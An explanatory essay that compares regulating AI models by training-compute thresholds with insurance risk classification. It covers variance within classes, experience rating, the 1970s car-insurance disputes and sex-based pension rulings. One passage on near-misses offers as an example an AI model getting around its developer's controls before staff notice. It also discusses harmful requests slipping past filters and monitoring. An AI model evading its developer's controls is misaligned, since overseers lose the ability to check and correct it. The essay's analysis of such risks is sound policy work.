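# Regulating AI by compute and other proxies for risk: what insurance classification shows

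## What risk classes are, and how AI law came to use training compute

Risk classification means sorting people, firms or products into groups by traits that an outsider can observe, so that one price or one rule can cover a whole group. Insurers have long done this. A life insurer charges by age, and a car insurer charges by age, address and type of car. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have sorted artificial intelligence (AI) models the same way. They wanted to place the heaviest duties on the models most likely to cause large-scale harm. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, so they chose the amount of computation used to train a model, which developers can count.

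A *proxy* is an observable trait that stands in for a risk nobody can observe directly. A *class* is a group of people or models that a rule treats alike because they share a value of the proxy. A *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which one class ends and the next begins.

### Why insurers and regulators use proxies

An insurer has to set a price before it knows what a customer will cost. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* (1980) describes three ways to do this. The insurer can rely on judgement alone. It can track one customer's losses for many years, which doesn't help in life insurance because the only claim comes at the end. Or it can track a group of similar customers for a shorter time and charge each of them the group's average. Most insurers charge group averages and use judgement when no record exists, as in the Academy's example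 of a worker in a new occupation. AI regulators are in much the same position as an insurer with no record.

Insurers often can't base prices on the trait that matters most, because they have no practical way to establish it. *Risk Classification*, a 1988 textbook chapter by Finger, reports that car insurers talk about whether a young driver is mature and responsible. An application form can't establish that, so they ask about age, sex and marital status. Regulators outside AI make similar substitutions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, a number that regulators can check although it doesn't measure harm.

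*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, treats every useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold divides them at a single point.

### Expected loss and misclassification

The proxy stands in for *expected loss*, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all the harms. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of enabling $20 million of fraud. Its expected loss is $1 million plus $2 million, or $3 million a year. Because expected loss depends on what could happen, two houses can have the same expected loss when their owners buy insurance, even if only one later burns down.

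A *false negative* is a high-risk member of the lightly regulated class, and a *false positive* is a low-risk member of the heavily regulated class. Raising a threshold tends to produce more false negatives, and lowering it tends to produce more false positives. Heim and Koessler see no precise answer to where the threshold should be, because a model's risk at any given amount of compute is so uncertain.

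### Training compute

The models behind chatbots consist of a very large set of numbers, called *parameters*. During training, the developer feeds a model text in pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and a program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

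For most large language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the correction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the rule to a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

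6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That model would need about 133 times as much computation to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in European law. An outsider can also estimate the total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of those chips, and more in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

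Heim and Koessler give several reasons why a regulator would want to know a model's training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text with less error, and models that predict better tend to be able to do more, whether useful or harmful. The calculation costs little. Developers plan large training runs carefully and know the approximate total in advance, so a duty to protect the model from theft can apply during training. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's data or design. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time and 10^26 about $70 million, so thresholds at these levels leave out academic groups and small firms. Other proxies come too late for a first sorting, because users can be counted only after release and abilities can be tested only once there is a model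 to test.

The same two writers call training compute a very crude proxy. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They would therefore use compute as an initial filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and base most decisions about safeguards on the results of that examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position and opposes any use of compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Others are more critical of compute as a proxy. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, recounts computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that the relation between compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

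One source of instability is *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how capable a model can be made with a given amount of training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the historical gain from better methods at two to six times a year. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations after two years would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^25 at the start. The models above a fixed statutory threshold therefore become more capable over time, and so do the models below it.

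The first important threshold came from the United States, where President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. European negotiators were working on the corresponding part of the EU's AI Act at about that time, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order as a benchmark for them. They set their threshold ten times lower and made it a *rebuttable presumption*, a rule that assigns a model to a class unless its provider proves that it does not belong there. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted its threshold that September and New York followed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 on the ground that smaller, specialised models might prove just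 as dangerous as the large ones it covered, which would make them false negatives.

### How much of the risk a threshold explains

An imperfect proxy may still separate the dangerous from the safe well enough to be useful. The law of total variance gives a way to check. Variance measures spread: take each member's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. However one sorts the members,

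total variance = variance between class averages + average variance within classes

with each class weighted by its share of the members. The variance between class averages is the part of the spread that the threshold accounts for. What remains is *within-class heterogeneity*, the spread of expected loss among members of the same class.

Take ten invented models, with expected losses in millions of dollars a year.

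| Class | Expected losses | Average | Variance within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (4 models) | 2, 2, 4, 40 | 12 | 262 |
| Below the threshold (6 models) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 12 | 3 | 16.33 |

The average over all ten is 6.6, so the two parts are:

between classes: 0.4 × (12 − 6.6)² + 0.6 × (3 − 6.6)² = 19.44

within classes: 0.4 × 262 + 0.6 × 16.33 = 114.60

The threshold accounts for only 19.44 of the total variance of 134.04, or about 14.5%, even though models above it are on average four times as risky as models below it. One model below the threshold, with an expected loss of 12, is riskier than three of the four above it. If "high-risk" means an expected loss of 10 or more, three of the four models in the heavily regulated class are false positives.

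The gap between the averages comes entirely from the model at 40. Without it, the other three models above the threshold average 2.67, slightly less than the class below. A proxy that put the model at 40 in one class and the other nine models in another would account for 92% of the variance, so the problem is not that two classes are too few.

Squaring gives extreme values a great deal of weight, though, and a regulator might reasonably look instead at the share of total expected loss above the threshold. The four models there account for 48 of the 66 million, or 73%, while four models picked at random would account for 40% on average. For an office that can examine only four models closely, this threshold is a decent starting point, even though it misses the model at 12 million.

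Real proxies may well do no better than the invented one. Suppose compute were related to risk only through the three links, and each link were linear with a correlation of 0.8, which would be high. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for about a quarter of the variance in risk.

### What happens inside a mixed class

If the developers of the four models above the threshold each paid an insurer the class average of $12 million, the developers of the three safer models would overpay by $10 million, $10 million and $8 million, and the developer of the riskiest would underpay by $28 million. This transfer from low-risk to high-risk members is a *cross-subsidy*. Whether it is a defect depends on what insurance is for, and *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* finds that public attitudes favor two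 conflicting aims, pricing each risk accurately and spreading losses over a group.

In a voluntary market the subsidy may not last. Finger imagines an insurer that charges every driver $100, though one group costs $50 each and another costs $150. A rival can win over the cheaper group with a price near $50. The first insurer is left with customers who pay $100 and cost $150, and if it raises its price, it loses more of its low-cost customers. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of people who know they are high risks to buy more insurance when the price does not reflect their risk. It ruined some early American life-insurance societies that charged members of every age the same price. Younger members left, the price rose for those who stayed, and more of them left. Dionne and Rothschild (2014), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, describe the extreme case as a "death spiral"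 that can destroy a market.

Insurers who cannot tell customers apart can sometimes get them to sort themselves. In the model that Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976, high-risk customers buy full cover at a high price, and low-risk customers choose a cheaper contract with a deductible, the part of any loss that the customer pays. The deductible has to be large enough to deter high-risk customers from choosing the cheaper contract. Low-risk customers therefore go without cover they would buy at a fair price, because they cannot prove that they are low-risk. An observable proxy for risk can reduce this problem but not end it, because, as Dionne and Rothschild point out, a group made up mostly of low-risk customers may still contain some high-risk ones.

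*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost of carelessness. A shopkeeper with full fire cover has less reason to have the wiring checked. Deductibles help here too, as does *experience rating*, which bases a member's charge on its own past losses as well as its class. The American Academy of Actuaries observes that an insurer who can correct prices afterwards can begin with rougher classes.

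### What actuaries ask of a proxy

Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, have written down their requirements for risk classes. The main American text is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005). The Board has been working on a revision for some years, and its *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the project as still in development. The requirements below roughly summarize the standard, read alongside the 1980 principles and Finger's chapter.

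- The proxy should predict losses. Actuaries have to show a correlation, or have other good grounds to expect one, but they need not prove a cause. The draft successor, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, would add that they need a rational explanation for the link.
- Members of a class should have similar expected losses. Actuaries call this homogeneity. It conflicts with the need for classes large enough to yield reliable averages, so finer sorting is not always better.
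- Sorting should cost less than it is worth. Finger's example is annual mileage. Say that low-mileage drivers cost an insurer $80, middling ones $100 and high-mileage ones $125, and that checking the mileage costs $20 a driver. The prices become $100, $120 and $145. If everyone paid about $100 before, nobody gains.
- Members should find the proxy hard to manipulate. "Blindness" is open to dispute, and the standard prefers a stated result on an eye test. Large jumps in price make matters worse, because a driver who can save $200 by slipping into the cheaper class has a good reason to lie.
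- The proxy should, if possible, reward care. A discount for sprinklers encourages owners to install them. The Academy treats this as desirable and not essential.

Training compute costs little to measure, at least compared with testing every model. It is less clear how well it resists manipulation. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule also cuts the model's ability, and with it the risk, as long as training methods stay the same. But a statute that attaches many duties to one number creates a *notch*, a threshold where a small change in the proxy causes a large jump in cost. Economists look for *bunching* at notches, which is an excess of firms or products just on the cheaper side. A developer at 1.05 × 10^25 operations can cut its training compute by 5%, lose very little ability, and leave the class.

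Classifying models by training compute does a poor job of encouraging developers to reduce risk. A developer who tests a model for months and one who skips the tests are in the same class if their training runs were the same size. The only way to get lighter treatment is to train with less compute. A fire insurer would create the same problem by giving discounts for small buildings but none for sprinklers.

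### Where the comparison with insurance is weak

When an insurer overcharges one driver, the extra money pays another driver's claims, but an unnecessary evaluation of a safe model benefits nobody. In the example of the ten invented models, if a regulator's duties cost $3 million a year for each model and halve its expected loss, applying them to the four models above the threshold would cost $12 million and prevent $24 million in losses, a net gain of $12 million. Applying them only to the models with expected losses of $40 million and $12 million would cost $6 million and prevent $26 million, a net gain of $20 million. Perfect sorting is therefore worth $8 million more than the threshold. If perfect sorting requires testing all ten models at more than $800,000 each, the crude threshold is the better choice, for the same reason that Finger's insurer does not check mileage.

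Regulators also lack claims data. A car insurer with a million policies can find out within a few years whether two classes differ in their losses, and can adjust its prices. AI has caused too few large harms for anyone to estimate the average loss above or below the 10^25 threshold, let alone apply experience rating to particular developers. The threshold could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone being able to tell from the record of losses.

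People who insure a house against fire are protecting their own property, but the catastrophes that American state laws address, with at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, would mostly harm third parties who have no contract with the developer. Something like moral hazard is therefore present from the start, even if no one buys insurance. Critics of insurance classes often object that some members of a lower-priced class are riskier than some members of a higher-priced one. Finger answers that such overlap is unavoidable, and that the only question is whether prices are more accurate with the proxy than without it. That is a good answer for an insurer whose mistakes average out over many small claims, but it is less reassuring when one model wrongly classed as low-risk could account for most of the harm.

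Finally, a government can make its scheme compulsory. Dionne and Rothschild (2011), in *Risk Classification and Health Insurance*, note that compulsory insurance reduces adverse selection and therefore the need to classify. In the simplest version of their model, where everyone must buy the same full cover, sorting people changes only who pays. The Academy accepts that compulsory programmes sometimes put everyone in a single class. AI law could in principle do the same by placing every model under identical duties. The obstacle is that those duties would be expensive for small developers and for the officials who would have to read the results. Compulsion removes most adverse selection because developers of safe models cannot leave the pool, but they can still train below the threshold or keep a product out of the jurisdiction.

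Some thresholds in AI policy use measures other than training operations. US limits on chip exports, for example, use the chip's rated performance. The thresholds that do count training operations stood as follows in December 2026.

| Training compute | Jurisdiction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union, AI Act | In force |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, S.B. 53 | In force since January 2026 |
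| 10^26 FLOP | United States, Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | United States, Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | United States, federal proposal | Not enacted |

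## Car insurance: measuring how much risk varies inside a class

The calculation for the ten invented models used each model's expected loss, which nobody knows for real drivers or AI models. But car insurers have millions of customers, some of whom claim more than once. In the 1970s, American researchers used these repeat claims to estimate how much risk varied among drivers whom insurers treated alike. Both sides then used the estimates in a political fight over whether insurers should group drivers this way.

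### The dispute of the 1970s

US car insurers had few classes before the 1950s. State Farm had two, farm and non-farm, until 1955, and by 1960 it had 108. *Issues And Needed Improvements In State Regulation Of The Insurance Business* (1979), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, attributes the growth partly to competition. Allstate and other companies that sold directly to the public offered low prices to drivers they judged safe. Older insurers were left with the costlier drivers, had to raise prices, and then created finer classes of their own. By the late 1970s, many insurers shared a plan with 161 classes, based mainly on age, sex, marital status and use of the car. To set a premium, insurers multiplied a base price for the place where the driver kept the car by the factor for the driver's class.

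Inflation then pushed premiums up, and the gaps between them became hard to defend in public. In GAO's example, a 24-year-old man in East Boston with no accidents in the previous year would have paid $2,512 to insure a three-year-old Chevrolet Malibu. An elderly resident of rural Deerfield, in the same state, who had had two accidents in that year would have paid $160 for the same cover on the same car.

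In 1976 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) published a study, funded by insurance industry groups, of how well insurers sorted drivers. In its California sample, 28% of men were less likely to have an accident than the average for women, and 13% of women were more likely to have one than the average for men. SRI estimated that classes and territories together accounted for 22% of the variance in expected loss. Underwriting (an insurer's decisions about whom to accept) and marketing accounted for another 8%, for a total of 30%.

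In December 1977, James Stone, the insurance commissioner of Massachusetts, banned insurers from using age, sex or marital status to set the state's 1978 car insurance prices, apart from a discount for older drivers. Stone cited the 30% figure in his decision and pointed out that 70% of the variance remained unexplained. He also objected that drivers can't control their age or sex, so the prices gave them no reason to drive better. His staff argued in technical papers that the average of a mixed class is not typical of its members, and that insurers should not base prices on class averages alone.

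SRI objected that people who quoted its figure kept adding the word "only" before it. The insurer Aetna said that no better process was known. An actuary whose view GAO reported said that some young men might well be very careful, and that anyone who could identify them for an insurer would make a fortune, because the insurer could win their business by undercutting its competitors. SRI did think that insurers could probably replace some of the disputed traits without losing much precision. In 1977 one company, Commercial Union, announced a plan that used driving experience, driving record and claims history in place of age, sex and marital status. GAO concluded that the accuracy of the existing classes was an open question, and found that most state insurance departments had never analysed it.

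Some of the price gap came instead from how insurers estimated and combined their rating factors. If young drivers cost twice as much as others, and city drivers twice as much as country ones, a young city driver pays four times the base price when the insurer multiplies the two factors, but three times when it adds the two surcharges. Massachusetts required insurers to switch to an additive method. Sant (1979), in the Federal Trade Commission working paper *Estimating Expected Losses in Auto Insurance*, reanalysed the state's 1975 claims and agreed that adding fitted them better. Sant also found that the way insurers usually estimated their factors overcharged people in the expensive classes and territories. An insurer can correct these errors in the averages without knowing how much risk varies inside a class.

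### Inferring hidden differences from claim counts

To estimate that spread, SRI gave each driver a personal claim rate, λ (lambda), which is the number of claims a year the driver would average in the long run. Claims that occur independently at a constant rate follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the yearly count equals its mean. If every driver in a class had a λ of 0.10, their claim counts would have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10. If λ differs from driver to driver, the counts are more spread out:

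variance of claim counts = mean of λ + variance of λ

This is the law of total variance again, with luck causing the variation within each driver's claims. An insurer that observes a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.11 can infer that λ has a variance of 0.01. The standard deviation of λ, the square root of its variance, is then 0.10, as large as the mean.

The evidence for this comes from the few drivers who claim more than once. The table shows what to expect from 10,000 drivers in one year.

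| Claims in the year | Every driver has λ = 0.10 | λ varies, with mean 0.10 and variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,048 | 9,091 |
| One | 905 | 826 |
| Two or more | 47 | 83 |

Both groups make about 1,000 claims, so the class average cannot distinguish them. The right-hand column follows SRI in assuming that λ has a gamma distribution, which is often used for quantities that cannot be negative. When the standard deviation equals the mean, this distribution puts many drivers at low rates and a few at much higher ones. The share of drivers with below-average risk is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, and they all pay for the average risk of 0.10. About one driver in 20 has more than three times the average risk.

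The 63% depends on the assumed curve. If a fifth of drivers had a λ of 0.30 and the rest had 0.05, the mean and variance of λ would be the same, but 80% of drivers would be below the average. Claim counts for a single year give a fairly direct estimate of how much λ varies between drivers, but a much weaker estimate of how many drivers are above and below the average.

The model also helps to judge SRI's figures on men and women. Suppose two classes are of equal size, each has a gamma curve of this shape, and one has twice the average risk of the other. In the riskier class, 39% of drivers are safer than the average of the safer class, and the split between classes explains only 9% of the variance in λ. Yet an insurer that merged the classes would overcharge the safer one by 50% on average. A class can therefore make prices a good deal more accurate, as SRI and the insurers maintained, even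 when the overlap is large and the class explains little of the variance. Stone was also right to complain that many individuals pay for risks they do not have.

### Efficiency and its critics

Actuaries use *efficiency* to mean the share of variance in expected loss that a set of classes accounts for. Woll's *A Study of Risk Assessment* (1979) illustrates the measure with ten equal-sized groups of drivers whose claim rates run from 0.01 to 0.10. Efficiency is 76% if the five lowest groups form one class and the five highest form another, but only 3% if the groups, in order of claim rate, alternate between the two classes.

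The measure is easy to misread. A task force of state insurance commissioners wrote in 1978 that the most detailed plans accounted for only about 20% of the variation in losses among individuals, but SRI's estimate was of the variation in expected losses, not actual losses. In the example with a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.11, luck produces ten elevenths of the variance in actual claims, so even an insurer that knew every driver's λ could account for only 9% of it.

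Woll also objected to SRI's assumption that each driver's λ stays constant. How much people drive, and in how much traffic, changes from year to year. These changes add to the variance of claim counts, and SRI's method counts them as lasting differences between drivers. It therefore overstates how much variation classes could explain, and so understates their efficiency. In Woll's example, if each driver's λ has a standard deviation of a quarter of its own average, the method understates efficiency by 23%. On this argument, the 30% efficiency figure was a lower bound.

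Woll addressed this by comparing two periods. A driver's luck in one period does not carry over to the next, so if drivers with more claims in the first period also have more in the second, a lasting difference between drivers must be the reason. Woll applied this to the accident records of about 2.5 million drivers in North Carolina. SRI's method gives a variance of 0.044 for their three-year accident rates. Comparing those three years with the fourth gives 0.034, so about a quarter of what SRI's method would have counted as differences between drivers did not last.

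Finger doubts that anyone can estimate efficiency well. He applies four formulas to the same 1,000 invented drivers and gets values for the variance of λ from 0.0034 to 0.0079, so the efficiency of any set of classes for those drivers would vary by a factor of more than two depending on the formula. He also objects that the measure ignores the cost of sorting and compares real classes with perfect knowledge, which no insurer can have. Walters (1981), in *Risk Classification Standards*, calls homogeneity the most controversial standard for insurance classes, with disagreement over whether and how to measure it.

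In *Insurance Classification*, Wortham (1986) questions whether society gains much from efficient classes. Insurers that compete by choosing their customers focus on deciding whom to turn away, and have less reason to cut overheads or improve service. The history of State Farm and Allstate gives this argument some support, because much of the sorting in the 1950s moved costly drivers from one company to another. Wortham wants governments to take responsibility for the classification criteria, since many people can't do without insurance.

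Efficiency is much easier to use for comparing how well two schemes sort the same people. Both efficiencies have the same denominator, the unknown total variance, so their ratio depends only on how far apart the class averages are under each scheme. An insurer can calculate those averages from ordinary claims data. If a regulator had claims data for AI, it could compare training compute with another proxy in the same way.

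### Experience rating

The model also gives a rule for experience rating, which car insurers often call merit rating. Let μ be the class average and let k be μ² divided by the variance of λ, so that a low k means large differences between drivers. With a gamma distribution, the best estimate of a driver's λ is:

(k + number of claims) ÷ (k/μ + number of years)

In the example μ is 0.10 and k is 1, so the estimate is (1 + claims) ÷ (10 + years). A new driver starts at the class average of 0.100. One year without a claim lowers the estimate to 1/11, or 0.091, and a year with one claim raises it to 2/11, or 0.182. A claim moves the estimate much further than a claim-free year does because claims are rarer. Ten claim-free years halve the starting estimate.

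Drivers in North Carolina differed in the way the model predicts. Woll groups them by their record over three years and gives each group's accident rate in the fourth.

| Accidents in three years | Share of drivers | Accidents per driver in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 0.056 |
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.230 |

Drivers with two accidents were almost three times as likely to have another as drivers with none. But so many drivers had clean records that they accounted for 73% of the fourth year's accidents. Allstate made a similar point when it argued to regulators that a driver's record could not replace age. The simple model also exaggerated the differences. It predicted that drivers with one accident would have 1.77 times the average accident rate, but their actual rate was 1.55 times the average.

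A driver's claims record can still add a great deal to a class. In Woll's simulations of Massachusetts drivers, classes without territories had an efficiency of 9% to 12%, and adding three years of each driver's claims raised it to between 26% and 29%. The two kinds of information work best together, because the same record means different things in different classes. One Massachusetts class averaged 0.36 claims a year, or more than one every three years, so a member with a single claim in three years was a better risk than the class average and should have had a discount. Measures of behavior don't replace classes, however. *Measuring Per Mile Risk for Pay-As-You-Drive Automobile Insurance* (Ferreira and Minikel, 2012) studied about 3 million car-years of insurance in Massachusetts and found that annual mileage predicted losses but could not replace the traditional factors.

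Some laws forbid insurers to use this information. New York, for example, bars experience rating in home insurance and in comprehensive car insurance, which covers theft and most damage not caused by collisions. In *The Cost of Legal Restrictions on Experience Rating*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2020) estimated the cost of such limits from the claims of 62,425 households that bought car and home insurance from one company between 1998 and 2006. They predicted each household's claim rates from its observable traits, then revised those predictions using the household's own claims.

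| Type of cover | Average cut, where the prediction fell | Average rise, where it rose | Households that would change their deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, collision | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| Car, comprehensive | 13% | 23% | 21% |
| Home | 14% | 28% | 15% |

The last column comes from a model of how households choose deductibles when premiums follow the revised predictions. Among households that would switch, cover would change by $178 to $347 on average. Barseghyan and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on how far unpriced differences in risk can distort demand. But nobody observed the households switching, and the result depends on an assumed degree of risk aversion. Some people support the limits because they keep insurance affordable for high-risk households with low incomes, and the estimate doesn't show whether that benefit outweighs the distortion.

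A law that sorts developers by training compute alone does not use the same information. For ordinary harms such as fraud, which happen often enough to measure, experience rating could correct some of the errors that result from using a compute threshold.

### Why clean records reveal little about catastrophes

Suppose that the average AI developer causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 years, and that developers differ as much as the drivers did, relative to the average. With μ at 0.001 and k still at 1, the estimate for a developer is (1 + catastrophes) ÷ (1,000 + years). One year without a catastrophe lowers the estimate by 0.1 per cent, from 0.001 to 0.000999, and halving it takes 1,000 such years. A catastrophe would double the estimate, but only after the harm had occurred.

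Even if developers differed more in risk, a regulator would learn almost nothing from a year without a catastrophe. If the variance of λ were ten times as great, k would be 0.1. A clean year would then lower the estimate by 1%, while a catastrophe would raise it about elevenfold.

Pooling the records of the whole industry helps a little. Twenty developers with five years each would provide 100 years of records. If each developer had an average rate of one catastrophe in 1,000 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophes in those records would be about 90%. If the rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 37%, so five years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the industry is safe.

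Measuring the spread inside a class takes far more data, because the evidence comes from members who suffer the same event twice. The amount needed grows with the inverse square of the rate. With a mean of 0.10 and k at 1, the extra variance reaches twice its sampling error after roughly 800 driver-years. With a mean of 0.001, this takes about 8 million developer-years. The method also assumes that a member's λ stays roughly the same from one period to the next. This assumption is reasonable for most drivers, but a developer can replace its main model within a year, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one.

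### Near-misses as substitute claims data

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For instance, an AI model might get around its developer's controls but do no damage before the staff notice. Near-misses are more common than catastrophes, so they might serve as claims data.

Suppose that developers average two near-misses a year, again with k at 1, and that each near-miss has a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The average catastrophe rate is still 0.001 a year. If a developer had no near-misses in its first year, its estimated near-miss rate would fall from 2 to 0.67, and its estimated catastrophe rate would fall to 0.00033. An estimate based only on catastrophes would take 2,000 years without one to fall that far. If the developer had six near-misses in that first year, its estimated catastrophe rate would rise to 0.0023. If the assumptions hold,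 a single year of reports is enough for useful experience rating.

The rule makes the doubtful assumption that a near-miss has the same 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe at every developer. A developer with close monitoring and several layers of safeguards might detect and report all six of its near-misses in a year, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. A careless developer might have three near-misses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, but notice and report only one. The rule would rate the careful developer as three and a half times as risky as the careless one, when it is actually a tenth as risky.

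Charging for near-misses would make the reports even less reliable. A driver who expects a surcharge has a reason to pay for a dented bumper and not report it, but a crash that injures someone is hard to hide. Most near-misses at an AI company would be easy to hide, and the easiest way to record fewer is to stop looking for them. A regulator could avoid some of this by keeping the reports separate from any penalty and using them only to find faults that several developers share, but it would then give up experience rating, at least for individual developers. Another option is for outside testers to make the same number of attempts to defeat each developer's safeguards, so that the count would not depend on how hard the developer looked.

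Someone would still have to estimate the chance that a near-miss becomes a catastrophe. One way is to break the path to catastrophe into steps that happen often enough to count. If 1 in 20 harmful requests gets past a filter, 1 in 10 of those gets a usable answer, and 1 in 10 of those answers escapes later monitoring, the chance of all three is 1 in 2,000. Each figure has to be measured on the cases that passed the step before. If a developer instead tests the three safeguards separately and multiplies the results, it will miss any weakness the safeguards share, and the true chance could be many times higher. Even a correct figure covers only the paths to catastrophe that someone has thought to test.

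## Sex-based pensions and premiums: when an accurate class is held unfair

The Massachusetts dispute was partly about accuracy, because nobody knew how well the insurers' classes sorted drivers. Pension funds that charged women more had better evidence. Women live longer than men on average, so a lifelong pension costs more to provide for a woman. Employers lost the American pension cases even though both sides accepted this.

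### Equal pensions in Manhart and Norris

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power's pension fund paid men and women of the same age, salary and length of service the same monthly pension. But the department deducted 14.84% more from a woman's pay than from a man's because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. Marie Manhart and other employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. The Supreme Court ruled for them in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978).

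*Sex Stereotyping and Statistics* (1983), a law review comment on the case, gives the figures behind such pricing. In 1980, American men aged 65 could expect to live another 14.02 years and women another 18.35. Suppose equal numbers of men and women retire at 65, each with $100,000 in a fund that earns no interest.

| | Average man | Average woman |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pension at separate rates | $7,133 | $5,450 |
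| Expected lifetime total at separate rates | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly pension at a single rate | $6,179 | $6,179 |
| Expected lifetime total at a single rate | $86,600 | $113,400 |

Separate rates give the average man and the average woman the same lifetime total. A single rate gives them the same yearly income, and so transfers about $13,400 from the average man to the average woman. Counting interest would reduce that transfer, because the extra payments to women come last. Each arrangement treats the sexes equally by only one measure, so the choice between them depends on whether equal pay in law means equal lifetime totals or equal yearly income.

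The Court's majority held that even a true generalisation about women was not a sufficient reason to treat an individual woman worse when it did not apply to her. A woman who died at 70, for example, had paid the higher contributions for her whole career and never collected the extra years of pension. There were many such women. If lifespans after 65 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of nine years for each sex, a randomly chosen man outlives a randomly chosen woman about 37% of the time. Sex would then account for about 5% of the variance in how long people live, although much of the rest is luck that no insurer could predict.

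The Department replied that it was charging for longevity and not for sex. The Court answered that longevity depends on many things and that the fund had considered only sex. It cited a study of American mortality around 1950, in which 20-year-old men could expect to reach 70.9 if married and 60.6 if divorced. The majority also rejected the argument that equal contributions would cheat men, because what a retiree collects depends on how long that person lives, which federal pay law treats as a factor other than sex.

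*Sex Stereotyping and Statistics* compares pension funds to an employer who provides free meals and finds that men eat 30% more than women. The employer can sensibly use that figure to decide how much food to buy, but deducting the extra cost from every man's salary would be discrimination, because some men eat little. Similarly, a pension fund may count the women on the payroll when it works out how much money it needs, provided that it doesn't charge each woman according to the average for women.

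Five years later, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to payments out of a pension plan. Arizona let its employees put aside part of their pay and take it at retirement as a lump sum, as a fixed number of payments, or as an *annuity*, an income that lasts until death. The state chose the insurers, and all of them paid women smaller annuities. One treated a woman as if she were a man six years younger. Nathalie Norris, who worked in a state agency, was putting aside $199.50 a month. Education Week (1983) reported that her lawyer told the justices the plan paid women $34 a month less than men.

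Arizona argued that the two annuities had about the same value, since the smaller payments would probably last longer. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that this calculation already used sex to predict how long someone would live, which the law forbade. He added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races. If accuracy were a defence, an employer could pay one race smaller pensions than another.

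Four justices disagreed. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in dissent that annuities exist because nobody can predict one person's lifespan, so an insurer has to rely on groups. He argued that sex is stable, easy to check and a good predictor of longevity, while a system that used every relevant trait would cost too much to run. He saw nothing arbitrary in prices that reflected an accepted difference in longevity. He also cited government estimates that equal benefits would cost at least $85 million a year if plans could move both sexes to a common rate, and at least $428 million if they had to raise women's pensions to the men's level.

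Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted with Marshall on the merits and with Powell on the remedy, so the ruling applies only to benefits from later contributions. Yohalem, writing for the Social Security Administration, dates these from August 1, 1983. By then Arizona had stopped offering annuities because it had lost in the appeals court.

The two rulings bind employers but not insurers. An employer may give a retiring man and a retiring woman equal lump sums and let each buy an annuity on the open market, where the woman will probably get less per month. O'Connor compared this to an employer who pays equal wages in a town where the shops charge women more.

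### The European ruling

A European Union directive of 2004 went further and regulated insurers themselves. In new contracts after December 21, 2007, a customer's sex could not affect premiums or benefits. But Article 5(2) let member states permit proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate published statistics supported its use. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the European Court of Justice whether the exemption was valid.

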